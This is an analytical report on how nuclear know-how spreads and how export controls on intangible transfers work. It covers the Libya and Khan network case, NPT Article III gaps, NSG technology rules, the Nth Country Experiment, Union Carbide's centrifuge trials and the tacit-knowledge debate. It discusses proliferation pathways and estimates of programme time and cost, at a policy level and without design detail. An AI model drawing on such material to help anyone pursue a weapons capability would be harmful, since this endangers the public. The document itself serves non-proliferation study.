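# Controlling intangible nuclear technology transfer: know-how, technical assistance and deemed exports

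## What intangible nuclear transfers are and why controls on goods miss them

Intangible technology transfer means passing on controlled knowledge through documents, electronic means, teaching, conversation or practical help, with or without a shipment of goods. In the nuclear field, this includes knowledge of how to make the material for a weapon, design the weapon, and build and run the plants required. Supplier governments have agreed on common controls for exports of nuclear material and equipment since the early 1970s. Their controls on knowledge came later and are harder to enforce, largely because knowledge can be passed on without a shipment that officials could inspect at a border.

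Libya's secret weapon programme, which ran until 2003, involved both kinds of transfer. In October 2003 a German ship, the BBC China, was carrying parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from the Persian Gulf towards Libya. American and British intelligence officers learned of the cargo, and a US Navy ship escorted the vessel to port, where investigators found several thousand components, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. US officials quoted in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* described the shipment as "several large crates". But the Arms Control Association reported that inspectors later said another container of centrifuge parts on the same ship had gone unnoticed.

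The designs for such machines moved by other routes. The parts came from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who built up Pakistan's enrichment programme. Police who raided a site in Johannesburg the following year found a videotape of the inner workings of Khan's laboratory and trunks full of its designs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, concluded in its report on Libya, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, including some about weapon design. The Jerusalem Post pointed out that a seller can pass on such files by e-mail or CD-ROM to a potentially unlimited number of customers. A foreign expert also worked with Libya's centrifuge technicians from the early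 1980s until 1992, bringing knowledge that a luggage search could not have detected.

### Fissile material and a weapon design

A nuclear weapon programme needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a design for a device to set that reaction off. The material is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can, from less than 1 per cent. The two forms are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by their very slight difference in weight. One centrifuge achieves so little separation that operators link large numbers of them in chains called cascades. Plutonium comes from uranium that has been in a reactor, and extracting it (reprocessing) requires a heavily shielded chemical plant.

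Either route takes industrial-scale work, while a fairly small group can work on a design, so analysts usually treat producing fissile material as the bottleneck. For programmes that choose uranium, the bottleneck is enrichment.

Libya's progress fits this view. The IAEA traced Libya's enrichment work back to the early 1980s. In 1984 Khan offered to sell centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who judged the scientific and industrial demands too great for the country. Libya later bought from Khan's network and, by its own account, first ran a single centrifuge successfully in 2000, nearly two decades after its enrichment work began. It then ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type, but the parts that arrived included no rotating components. Libya told inspectors that it had never produced any enriched uranium. It also received documents on weapon design and manufacture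 from the network in late 2001 or early 2002, but according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), Libya stated that it had not assessed whether they were credible.

Libya's case shows that a state can hold weapon documents and remain far from a weapon. Libya never tried to use the documents, and the inspectors judged that it lacked the capability to design or make weapon components. The case therefore does not show how long developing those components would have taken.

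Another reason small quantities of material can matter is that the experiments that produce them train the people who carry them out. Libya had also separated a very small amount of plutonium without declaring it, and a Western diplomat quoted in Business Recorder's *Libya secretly made bomb grade plutonium* (2004) said the key thing was "the know-how, not the amount".

### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in people

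Writers on proliferation divide know-how into explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store, copy and send it, for example as a blueprint, a parts list or a computer file. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", according to a definition by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi that *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) adopted. People gain it by practice or from someone who already has it, usually in person.

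Carrigan gives the example of Iran, where engineers had the materials and plenty of information for making centrifuges, but a significant number of their machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin on them, and had to learn to wear gloves. This is an imperfect example of tacit knowledge, because a manual can include an instruction to wear gloves. Some of what is called tacit knowledge has simply not been written down, and scholars disagree about how much of the rest can be.

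Export control law distinguishes technical data from technical assistance. Technical data is technology in recorded form, such as drawings, plans, manuals and computer files. Technical assistance is technology that people convey through instruction, training, consulting or working alongside the recipient. This distinction does not exactly match the one between explicit and tacit knowledge, because technical data can hold only explicit knowledge while assistance can convey both. For example, a consultant can read figures aloud from a drawing and also correct a technician's handling of a tool. A rule that covers only documents therefore misses all the tacit knowledge and some of the explicit knowledge.

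### How the knowledge travels

Publication reaches the most people and is the hardest form of transfer to control afterwards. Carrigan notes that Iraqi centrifuge scientists drew on specifications in a 1960 report by the engineer Gernot Zippe, and Libyan chemists surveyed the literature when they became interested in fluorine chemistry, which matters for making the uranium gas that centrifuges use. States that cannot find what they need in print can steal it. Soviet spies took American bomb blueprints during the Second World War, and Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s.

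Suppliers transfer documents through both the black market and ordinary business. In the 1980s Libya acquired two boxes of microfiches on fuel-cycle plants through an intermediary, and inspectors who analysed them found designs for recovering plutonium from spent fuel, the Los Angeles Times (2008) reported. Between 1989 and 1991 Libya bought centrifuge information from Khan, which it considered poor value. The IAEA found that in 1981 a West European company bidding to build a uranium conversion plant had given Libya many detailed drawings of buildings and chemical processes. The negotiations ended and nobody built the plant, but Libya already had the drawings. For most of the fuel cycle outside enrichment, Libya obtained its technology mainly as documents.

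When documents are not enough, states seek know-how from people. The clearest example of a consultant is the expert who spent about a decade with Libya's technicians, who still had no working centrifuge when he left. States also send their own people abroad to train. A group of Libyan scientists studied fluorine chemistry in an East European country in the mid-1980s. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and some members of the wider South African programme travelled under Atoms for Peace, the American scheme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. People can learn as much from working abroad as from a course. Waldo Stumpf, later head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board, worked on the German fast breeder reactor at Karlsruhe and took what he learned home.

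Carrigan argues that training abroad is the main channel for transferring nuclear know-how. She says successful programmes almost never recruit foreigners for significant work. Instead, they send their own scientists to foreign laboratories in the early years and then bring them back. She examines only South Africa in detail, but lists Britain, France, China, Pakistan, India, Iraq and Iran as following the same pattern. If she is right, much of the important transfer happens openly inside the supplier's own country, often at the supplier's invitation.

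Electronic transfer is mainly a faster way to move knowledge obtained from other sources. It makes stolen, bought and freely given documents equally easy to copy, and it lets an adviser answer questions without travelling. The owner of a file may not notice that it has been copied, because the original stays in place.

### The gap in the Treaty

The main international agreement, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, was written around things that inspectors can count. It opened for signature in 1968, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text. Article III.2 forbids parties to provide two classes of item to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply, meaning IAEA inspection and accounting to detect diversion of nuclear material. The two classes are nuclear material and "equipment or material especially designed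 or prepared" for processing, using or producing the kinds of material that can fuel a weapon. Neither includes knowledge, so Article III.2 alone would require safeguards when a company ships one purpose-built centrifuge but not when it hands over the plans for a whole enrichment plant.

Other articles narrow the gap. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to assist any non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make a nuclear weapon, and under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to seek or receive such assistance. These articles prohibit any form of help with a bomb, including spoken advice. Article III.1 also obliges non-nuclear-weapon parties to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, regardless of where the plant that handles it came from. The remaining problem is enrichment and reprocessing know-how, which has civilian uses and which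 a supplier can share in good faith. Article III.2 does not require the supplier to attach conditions to that know-how, even if the recipient stays outside the Treaty, or joins and then hides a plant, as Libya did.

Article IV, by contrast, promotes trade. It commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and "scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. The article that restricts trade does not mention information.

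Governments still disagree about what this promise requires, and Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025) describe their positions in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*. States in the Non-Aligned Movement claim a right of access to training, research and technical support without discrimination, and say supplier controls infringe it. The United States has argued that the right is conditional and that a supplier may first judge whether a transfer fits the Treaty's non-proliferation aims. France once proposed that the right covers only non-sensitive items. Both sides can cite Article IV, which requires peaceful use to conform with Articles I and II but contains no exception for sensitive technology. The objection to supplier controls also applies to any control on teaching or documents, and China, although a member of the suppliers' group, has carried the complaint into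 three UN General Assembly resolutions since 2021.

### From a list of goods to a list with technology

Article III.2 left "especially designed or prepared" undefined. Fifteen supplier and would-be supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle what the phrase covered and on what terms they would export such items. Their list, published by the IAEA in September 1974, became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. The Zangger Committee (2026) now has 39 members and last amended the list in November 2025. Its understandings are not binding in international law, and each member applies them through its own export legislation. Because the committee exists to interpret Article III.2, its list consists of materials, plants and equipment. A history of the committee reprinted in the James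 Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) describes repeated revisions to keep up with technical change, all of which described physical items in more detail.

India's nuclear explosion of 1974 showed that a state could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes, which prompted suppliers to go further. Seven governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, which was then outside the Treaty, began meeting in London in 1975. The group grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 participating governments, by its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

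The guidelines that the suppliers published in 1978 added controls on some technology. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) defines "technology" as "technical data in physical form" that the supplying country considers important to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plants, and it exempts published data. (Heavy water allows some reactors to run on natural uranium.) On its face, the definition leaves out an engineer's advice and a student's training, and arguably a document sent over a telephone line.

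Suppliers could not track drawings once they had transferred them, so they focused on plants instead. A recipient of enrichment technology had to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it later built. For at least 20 years after the first such plant started up, suppliers would conclusively presume that any other plant of that type used the transferred technology, even if the recipient claimed to have developed it independently. But the rule bound only governments that had bought the technology openly and signed the undertaking, not anyone who stole it or bought it from smugglers.

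Enforcement at home was a further weakness. On the day they announced the guidelines, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland each told the IAEA that they could not yet fully apply the technology provisions because they lacked the necessary laws. They could already control goods under customs law, but they needed new legislation to control drawings. The NSG later widened its definition of technology to include technical assistance as well as data, as the *Trigger List Referred to in Guidelines* records.

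### Where a government can act

A government can try to keep knowledge inside the laboratory or firm that holds it by classifying documents, guarding sites, vetting staff and discouraging publication. A supplier can also sell a working plant on terms that withhold the knowledge needed to copy it, an arrangement called black-box supply. These measures do not stop the spread of designs already in circulation.

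Governments usually control the transfer itself by requiring a licence, which can cover an e-mailed drawing, a consulting contract or a training course as well as a physical shipment. Some countries also have deemed export rules, which treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, even in conversation, as an export to that person's own country. Licensing rules for intangible transfers depend heavily on exporters to recognise that they hold controlled technology and to ask permission. Customs checks do not back these rules up, and even for physical cargo, as with the BBC China, the authorities needed an intelligence tip to know which ship to divert.

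Controls on the recipient include promises of peaceful use, a veto over passing the technology on, and safeguards. These controls are attractive because inspectors have a better chance of finding an enrichment plant than a memory stick. But the IAEA found that Libya, while under a safeguards agreement, had imported nuclear material and carried out nuclear activities without reporting them from the early 1980s until the end of 2003.

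The remaining option is to control the people who have the knowledge. Governments have screened visa applicants, paid weapons scientists to stay in civilian work, imposed sanctions on individuals and, in some cases, killed them. These measures have not always focused on the right people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American programmes concentrated on keeping Russian weapons scientists from leaving. But by 2003, according to Carrigan, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. She proposed that states tell the IAEA who is going where to work or train.

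## Starting from published information: the Nth Country Experiment and the centrifuge trials

Libya obtained documents on weapon design and never used them. Two American projects of the 1960s instead began with capable people and few or no secrets. In the first, a weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb from unclassified literature. In the second, a government contractor built gas centrifuges to learn how hard it would be for other countries to do so. Both teams succeeded, according to their sponsors, and writers still cite them as evidence that secrecy offers little protection. Whether the projects support that conclusion depends on what each team already knew and what help it had.

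### Three physicists and a library

When France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began writing about an "Nth country problem", meaning that an unknown number of other states might follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In spring 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to measure one part of the problem, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified government records.

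*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints the operating rules, under which the experiment was to find out whether a few well-trained people, with modest effort and no contact with classified information, could design a credible nuclear explosive. The explosion had to be "militarily significant". The rules gave no figure for this, but told the team to imagine a weapon that would strengthen a small nation's position in foreign relations if it built a few. James Frank, an experienced Livermore weapon designer, handled the technical correspondence and edited the record.

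David Dobson and David Pipkorn began working half-time in May 1964 on a project that everyone expected to last a year. Robert Selden, an Army officer on assignment to the laboratory, joined full-time in March 1965. The three men's theses dealt with radioactive decay, solid-state physics and liquid helium. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden knew so little of the subject that he struggled to recall everything he could at his Washington interview for the assignment, and he found it strange that the interviewer did not seem to mind how little he knew.

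They were novices in weapons but above-average physicists. When someone at a later briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank thought not and placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, according to documents from the National Security Archive. The physicists acknowledged that they had two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could work, and they could read two decades of open literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors.

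In December 1964 the designers in the Nth Country Experiment chose a plutonium implosion weapon, the type the United States dropped on Nagasaki, over the simpler uranium type that destroyed Hiroshima. One reason was that implosion seemed a more sophisticated and appealing challenge. They later said they could have finished the simpler weapon much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, the two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

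By December 1965 the team had a complete first design, which they later thought reflected a lower level of understanding. They kept thinking that another month or two would be enough. They settled on a final design in September 1966 and delivered the full report in December, and the laboratory "tested" the device on 10 April 1967. The work took about three person-years. According to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), almost half of that went on the final report and other paperwork, although the designers said that writing things down had also improved their understanding.

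### Answers to the test requests

At Livermore, a committee of senior staff stood in for the people who would run a bomb programme's experiments and large calculations. To request a test, the physicists wrote down the problem, the conditions and the result they wanted, and the committee wrote back with an answer. For calculations, they received the results but not the computer codes. In May 1965 they proposed a first test of one explosive component. By the autumn they had a second version, which they adopted with small changes after a hypothetical test. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) mentions "a few controlled explosions", but the declassified chronology describes both the test of the second version and the final test as hypothetical.

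The committee insisted on written messages because it worried that a raised eyebrow could tell a physicist he was on the right track. It also limited its experiments to techniques in the open literature and never volunteered information. Frank compared the committee to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

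The answers still gave the team guidance in one respect that a real programme would lack. Every result came from people who had designed working bombs, and the team did not have to build apparatus, learn to take the measurements or work out why an experiment had failed. A new programme would have to do all this itself and could not be sure that its results were right. A team can move quickly from the first version of a component to the second when experts supply the outcome of each trial.

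The setting was also unusual because the three held security clearances and worked inside the laboratory fence. They kept a list of possible leaks, which included an odd paperweight on a neighbour's desk and a seminar notice that a secretary hurried to collect because it was not yet declassified. Dobson observed that colleagues' casual remarks were worth thinking about only because the speakers knew how bombs worked.

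In other respects the arrangement held the team back. In the first year and a half the physicists were embarrassed by how little they knew, so they put off some requests and dropped others. Later they spent much time wording requests so that the replies would be usable. They said coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem. They could not discuss their ideas with the people supporting them, which Frank considered a serious handicap, since designers normally improve their work by defending it to colleagues. A real programme could also change a design while building the device, which this team could not do.

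The surviving record contains no sign that the committee steered the design. It did supply reliable data on request, so the experiment cannot show how long a country without a weapons laboratory would take to produce the same data. Livermore compiled the full set of questions and answers as a separate secret report in October 1967. That report would show how much the replies revealed, but the National Security Archive has not posted it.

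### How Livermore judged the design

Frank summarized the outcome in two conclusions and added a third about cost. Energy Department reviewers blacked out all three before releasing the summary report. They also removed the list of publications the team had used, the expected size of the explosion, and most of the design. American law treats any nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if every source was public.

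Only fragments of Eby and Germain's critique remain. Livermore's calculations, which used codes the team did not have, differed from the team's on two numbers. On one point, which the redactions obscure, the reviewers said that confidence in the expected yield seemed "unwarranted". Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, concluded in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that nothing in the summary report showed that anyone except the three physicists expected the weapon to work. He guessed that it would have produced a few kilotons at most, and called it potentially misleading to cite the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design.

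Later releases have weakened the first part of his case. In the briefing that Dobson and colleagues transcribed, Frank told officials that the experiment had been a success and that this fact was unclassified. A State Department notice from the same period described a "workable" design. On the day of the hypothetical test, the committee gave the team, as the would-be sixth nuclear power, a small cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

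So Livermore did believe that the design would work. Wellerstein's doubt about its explosive power still stands, because he had already seen Dobson's recollection and found "order of magnitude" too vague, and no released document gives a figure. Livermore also based its verdict on calculation. Wellerstein points out that American and Soviet designers trusted their calculations because thousands of nuclear explosions had allowed them to correct their equations. The three physicists thought their design credible without a test, but they had no such record to check it against, and neither would an Nth country.

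### What the exercise left out

The experiment covered only the design of the weapon. It excluded engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear material, and its rules required the team to assume that any material could be made into any shape. The team did not have to machine parts, assemble a device or keep a secret organisation running for years.

The cost estimates in the summary report show how much the experiment left out by assuming that fissile material was available. A reactor and the plants to process its fuel would cost about $60 million in the prices of the day and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. The complex that turned the plutonium into five to ten weapons a year would need about 400 more people. The estimates did not include construction time. The design, by comparison, had taken three person-years. This supports the usual view that fissile material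 is the bottleneck, although the experiment did not test it.

Popular accounts often go further. In *No Experience Necessary*, Stober (2003) writes that three young physicists with no nuclear knowledge proved they could design a working bomb. Nautilus concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could do the same. That conclusion leaves out the selection of the physicists and the laboratory staff who answered their questions. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) more cautiously treats the outcome as undetermined.

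Frank was closer to the sceptics than his announcement of success suggests. He told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but that most technical people would find knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. The National Security Archive takes him to mean tacit knowledge, on which MacKenzie and Spinardi later wrote the classic study.

### Union Carbide builds centrifuges

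A second set of studies dealt with producing the nuclear material, a problem Livermore had set aside. American scientists had tried centrifuges during the Second World War but gave up because the machines kept breaking down. Soviet scientists and their German and Austrian prisoners later solved the problem. One of the prisoners was Gernot Zippe, whose 1960 report Iraqi engineers later used. According to the National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012), the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, brought him to Washington for a full briefing in 1957 and hired him the next year to reproduce his Soviet work at the University of Virginia. His machine was much simpler than the ones American and West German engineers were then developing.

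This alarmed the commission, because West German and Dutch engineers were doing similar work without secrecy. One senior official thought that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop the technology, and the commission began to press for classification. In February 1960 analysts at its contractor, the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, reported that a small secret plant that could supply a few weapons "would not be too difficult" to build. Their estimate assumed that centrifuges would work when connected together, but they knew of nobody who had run even two that way.

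The commission then had Union Carbide try it. Officials had considered a development programme of $2 million a year but apparently chose a smaller one that would answer the proliferation question without a pilot plant. A team of no more than 15 people solved the technical problems within 15 months. They learned to make every component themselves and ran a small cascade at 80 per cent efficiency.

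This is better evidence than the Livermore exercise in one way, because the team built and ran machines. But the team started from a far better position, with a proven Soviet design that Zippe had already spent two years reproducing in Virginia, the commission's money and the backing of American industry. A machinist in the Soviet programme saw little progress in the late 1940s and remembered a colleague doubting that centrifuges would ever work on an industrial scale. The 15 months therefore measure how long a competent team needed once others had found a workable design. They are weak evidence of how long it takes to find one, or of how a team would manage in a country without good machine shops. But a later programme could start with part of the same advantage, since Zippe's report was public.

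To allow for such differences, Union Carbide's analysts divided countries into three classes by industrial development and estimated how long each class would need to build a small plant that could supply a weapon. In 1964 they revised the estimates and added the effect of knowing about American progress.

| Type of country, with examples | 1960 estimate | 1964, without US knowledge | 1964, with US knowledge |
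|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | About 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Brazil, Israel) | About 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Little industry (Egypt) | About 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The Energy Department withheld the 1964 figures when it released the full study, but they survive in a summary that the commission sent to the White House in 1965. By these estimates, know-how would save roughly two or three years for a country that could build centrifuges anyway. The least developed countries could not build them without know-how, and would need several other things as well. These are one contractor's judgements about countries where it had run no trials. The 1960 figures are close to the 1964 figures for countries with American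 knowledge, so the earlier study may have overestimated access to that knowledge.

### Kemp's argument and the replies

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, makes the fullest case that such help no longer matters much. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. The machine's requirements have not changed, but ordinary engineering has improved everywhere, and tools that were advanced in the 1950s are now common. Small centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect. If he is right, controls on technology cannot stop a determined state, and governments should concentrate on why states want weapons.

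He supports this with the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and with formerly secret American and British studies. In the MIT News interview *3 Questions*, he counted 21 programmes and said his research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. By his account, the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could now match. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the article's estimate that a plant producing enough uranium for one bomb a year would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, and would cost perhaps as little as $20 million in 2014.

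Kemp's evidence is uneven. The 15-month timing for Union Carbide comes from his own earlier research, so it does not independently confirm his argument, and the team already had a working design. He names Italy and Sweden as countries that developed centrifuges on their own and stopped short of weapons, but Union Carbide had put Sweden in its most advanced class, and neither case is much evidence of what a poor state could do. His count also needs care because in an earlier article, quoted in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), he wrote that at least 20 countries had "built or acquired" the technology. A state that acquired it from someone else is not an example of independent development.

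Libya is the most awkward case for Kemp, because it had years of foreign help and still took nearly two decades to run one machine. He argues that states must know how to run a research programme, and that politics, bureaucracy and culture held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He accepts that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse, so a control may have hindered Libya even if Sweden could have ignored it. This is a considerable concession, because suppliers worry a great deal about states like Libya and Iraq.

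Other specialists have mostly debated how much policy should change. *Zippe's Centrifuges* endorses Kemp's view and says that technical measures alone cannot limit proliferation. Peter Jenkins, writing on the foreign policy site LobeLog, called the article well researched and worth a wide debate. But he noted that Americans had argued since 1945 over whether to restrict supply or reduce demand, and doubted that one article would settle the question. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, speaking at the Wilson Center, said that most Western experts had thought centrifuges too complex until the mid-1990s, which helped the Iranian, North Korean and Libyan programmes escape notice. If so, the conclusions that Union Carbide reached in secret in 1960 had little influence on later experts.

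Kemp wants governments to reconsider how much effort they put into restricting supply. Most states with centrifuges did not go on to build weapons, in his view because they faced no pressing threat and valued their ties with countries that opposed proliferation. Defenders of export controls can accept this and still value delay, because a programme that takes nine years instead of seven gives inspectors more time to find it and diplomats more time to change the government's mind.

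## Tacit knowledge: what documents leave out

How long a control on know-how can delay a programme depends partly on how far the programme could get with documents alone. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that documents leave out a good deal. They were writing about disarmament and wanted to challenge the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the knowledge will always exist.

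MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing and making a nuclear weapon takes judgement that nobody has fully written down. People learn it through practice, working beside those who already have it. These skills decay when people stop using them, and die out if a generation of designers retires without successors. A later government could then hold every diagram and report from the old programme and still have to reinvent part of the weapon. They suggested that a gap of two generations might be long enough for this to happen.

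The same thing happens in ordinary science. The Berkeley physicists who invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers about it in the 1930s, but other laboratories often could not build one without someone trained at Berkeley. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the time, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his worked. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by Michael Dennis, describes this history in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

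MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the 1995 article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*. The article predicts that a programme that inherits only documents may find the work no easier than the first programme did, and that its copy may differ from the original because its engineers have to fill the gaps in their own way.

### Los Alamos and its successors

In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of a bomb. The laboratory was first planned for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

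Some of this growth had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. The laboratory took on purifying plutonium, and in 1944 it found that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the first tiny samples, which forced a change of design. A later team could have learned this from one sentence in a report. But many of the hardest problems were in engineering, and the physicists ended up designing and testing parts they had expected to buy. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that written knowledge from metallurgy and other fields might have been enough to solve these problems. They doubt it, but call their conclusion tentative because historians had not studied the period with this question in mind.

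Evidence about later weapons comes from unclassified interviews with nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff, mostly from Los Alamos and Livermore. By then designers used computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but described them as approximations. One said the programs accounted for 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25 per cent of the measured explosive power.

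Knowing when to trust the program took experience. A recruit with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, and another about seventy. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". Production also depended on the designers' judgement. When a component arrived with a nick or scratch, the factory asked the laboratory whether it mattered, and Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each type of weapon.

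The interviewees had an interest in stressing tacit knowledge. Some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and a skill that can be maintained only through practice is a good reason to keep testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that tacit knowledge's role was not denied by the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban, or by the computer specialists, who had a motive to defend their programs. This is a fair answer, but a larger problem is that most of the interviewees had worked on compact modern warheads with little margin for error. Simpler and heavier bombs tolerate more error, so a new programme might need less tacit knowledge than Livermore did.

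Judgement in the laboratories was also collective. A design went into production only after intensive review, and younger designers took their results to senior colleagues who had seen real tests. The group and its hierarchy therefore decided whose judgement counted. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, argued that the content and importance of tacit knowledge are always open to dispute in principle, and that the positions people take reflect social interests. If so, an outside analyst cannot simply list the skills a foreign programme lacks, because the experts may disagree about what the skills are. Testing limited these disputes because designers seldom disagreed about whether a bomb had failed, even when they disagreed about the cause.

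Pauses in testing give the most direct evidence that tacit knowledge decays. During a three-year voluntary moratorium that began in 1958, some senior staff left, and those who stayed came to trust their computer programs more. A later underground test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. After American testing stopped again in the 1990s, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson found the laboratories training new scientists to look after devices they could not test, and trying to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s. Gusterson (2005) writes that even a change of glue in an old weapon could cause alarm.

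In these examples, confidence drifted from reality within working laboratories. Nobody has observed the complete loss that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind, because no established nuclear power has disarmed. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) uses their argument to explain how disarmament could become harder to reverse, but accepts that a state determined to rebuild, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so.

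### Two attempts to copy the same bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, helped both Britain and the Soviet Union try to copy the American plutonium bomb. He worked at Los Alamos as a member of the British mission while spying for the Soviets. In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description and diagram of the bomb design that the United States tested the next month and then used on Nagasaki. Dennis points out that Britain had Fuchs in person, while Moscow had only his documents.

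Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues received the papers in the second half of 1945. They had already begun their own design but decided it would be safer to copy one that worked. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the design centre, someone asked why he wanted so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later wrote that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work, because Soviet staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The engineering seems to have caused the most trouble. The scientists had little experience of production, and in 1948 a mechanical engineer came in as Khariton's deputy to take charge of it. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 differed only in minor ways from the American one.

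Britain started work on its bomb in 1947, after an American law had ended wartime cooperation. The written records had stayed at Los Alamos, so British veterans of the laboratory helped to compile a manual from memory. Fuchs was particularly useful because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work, and he had also taken papers. The veterans could list the parts of the bomb and explain how it worked. But the group of more than twenty had not covered every part of the laboratory, and they did not know how to carry out some of the manufacturing steps.

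In 1944 British planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British team also gave up on copying the American bomb exactly. It thought the American way of preparing the bomb for flight was unsafe, and had to change the design to suit a different method. It tested the resulting bomb in October 1952.

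Both predictions seem to hold, since each copy took longer than the original and came out different. Yet Britain, with experienced people, took five years, while the Soviet Union, with only documents, took four. If personal experience were the main constraint, Britain should have been faster. There are good explanations for its slower pace, since Stalin gave the work top priority, while the British team had less money for producing material and had to compete with other government bodies for skilled staff. But if priorities and budgets could outweigh the advantage of having experienced people, the dates are weak evidence of how much skill matters.

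### What the dates can measure

The same difficulty affects the wider record. These dates come from MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology.

| Programme | Start and first test | Help from earlier bomb designers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | Fuchs's documents |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | Los Alamos veterans and a manual written from memory |
| France | 1955–1960 | No significant contact |
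| China | About 1955–1964 | Some notes left behind by Soviet advisers |

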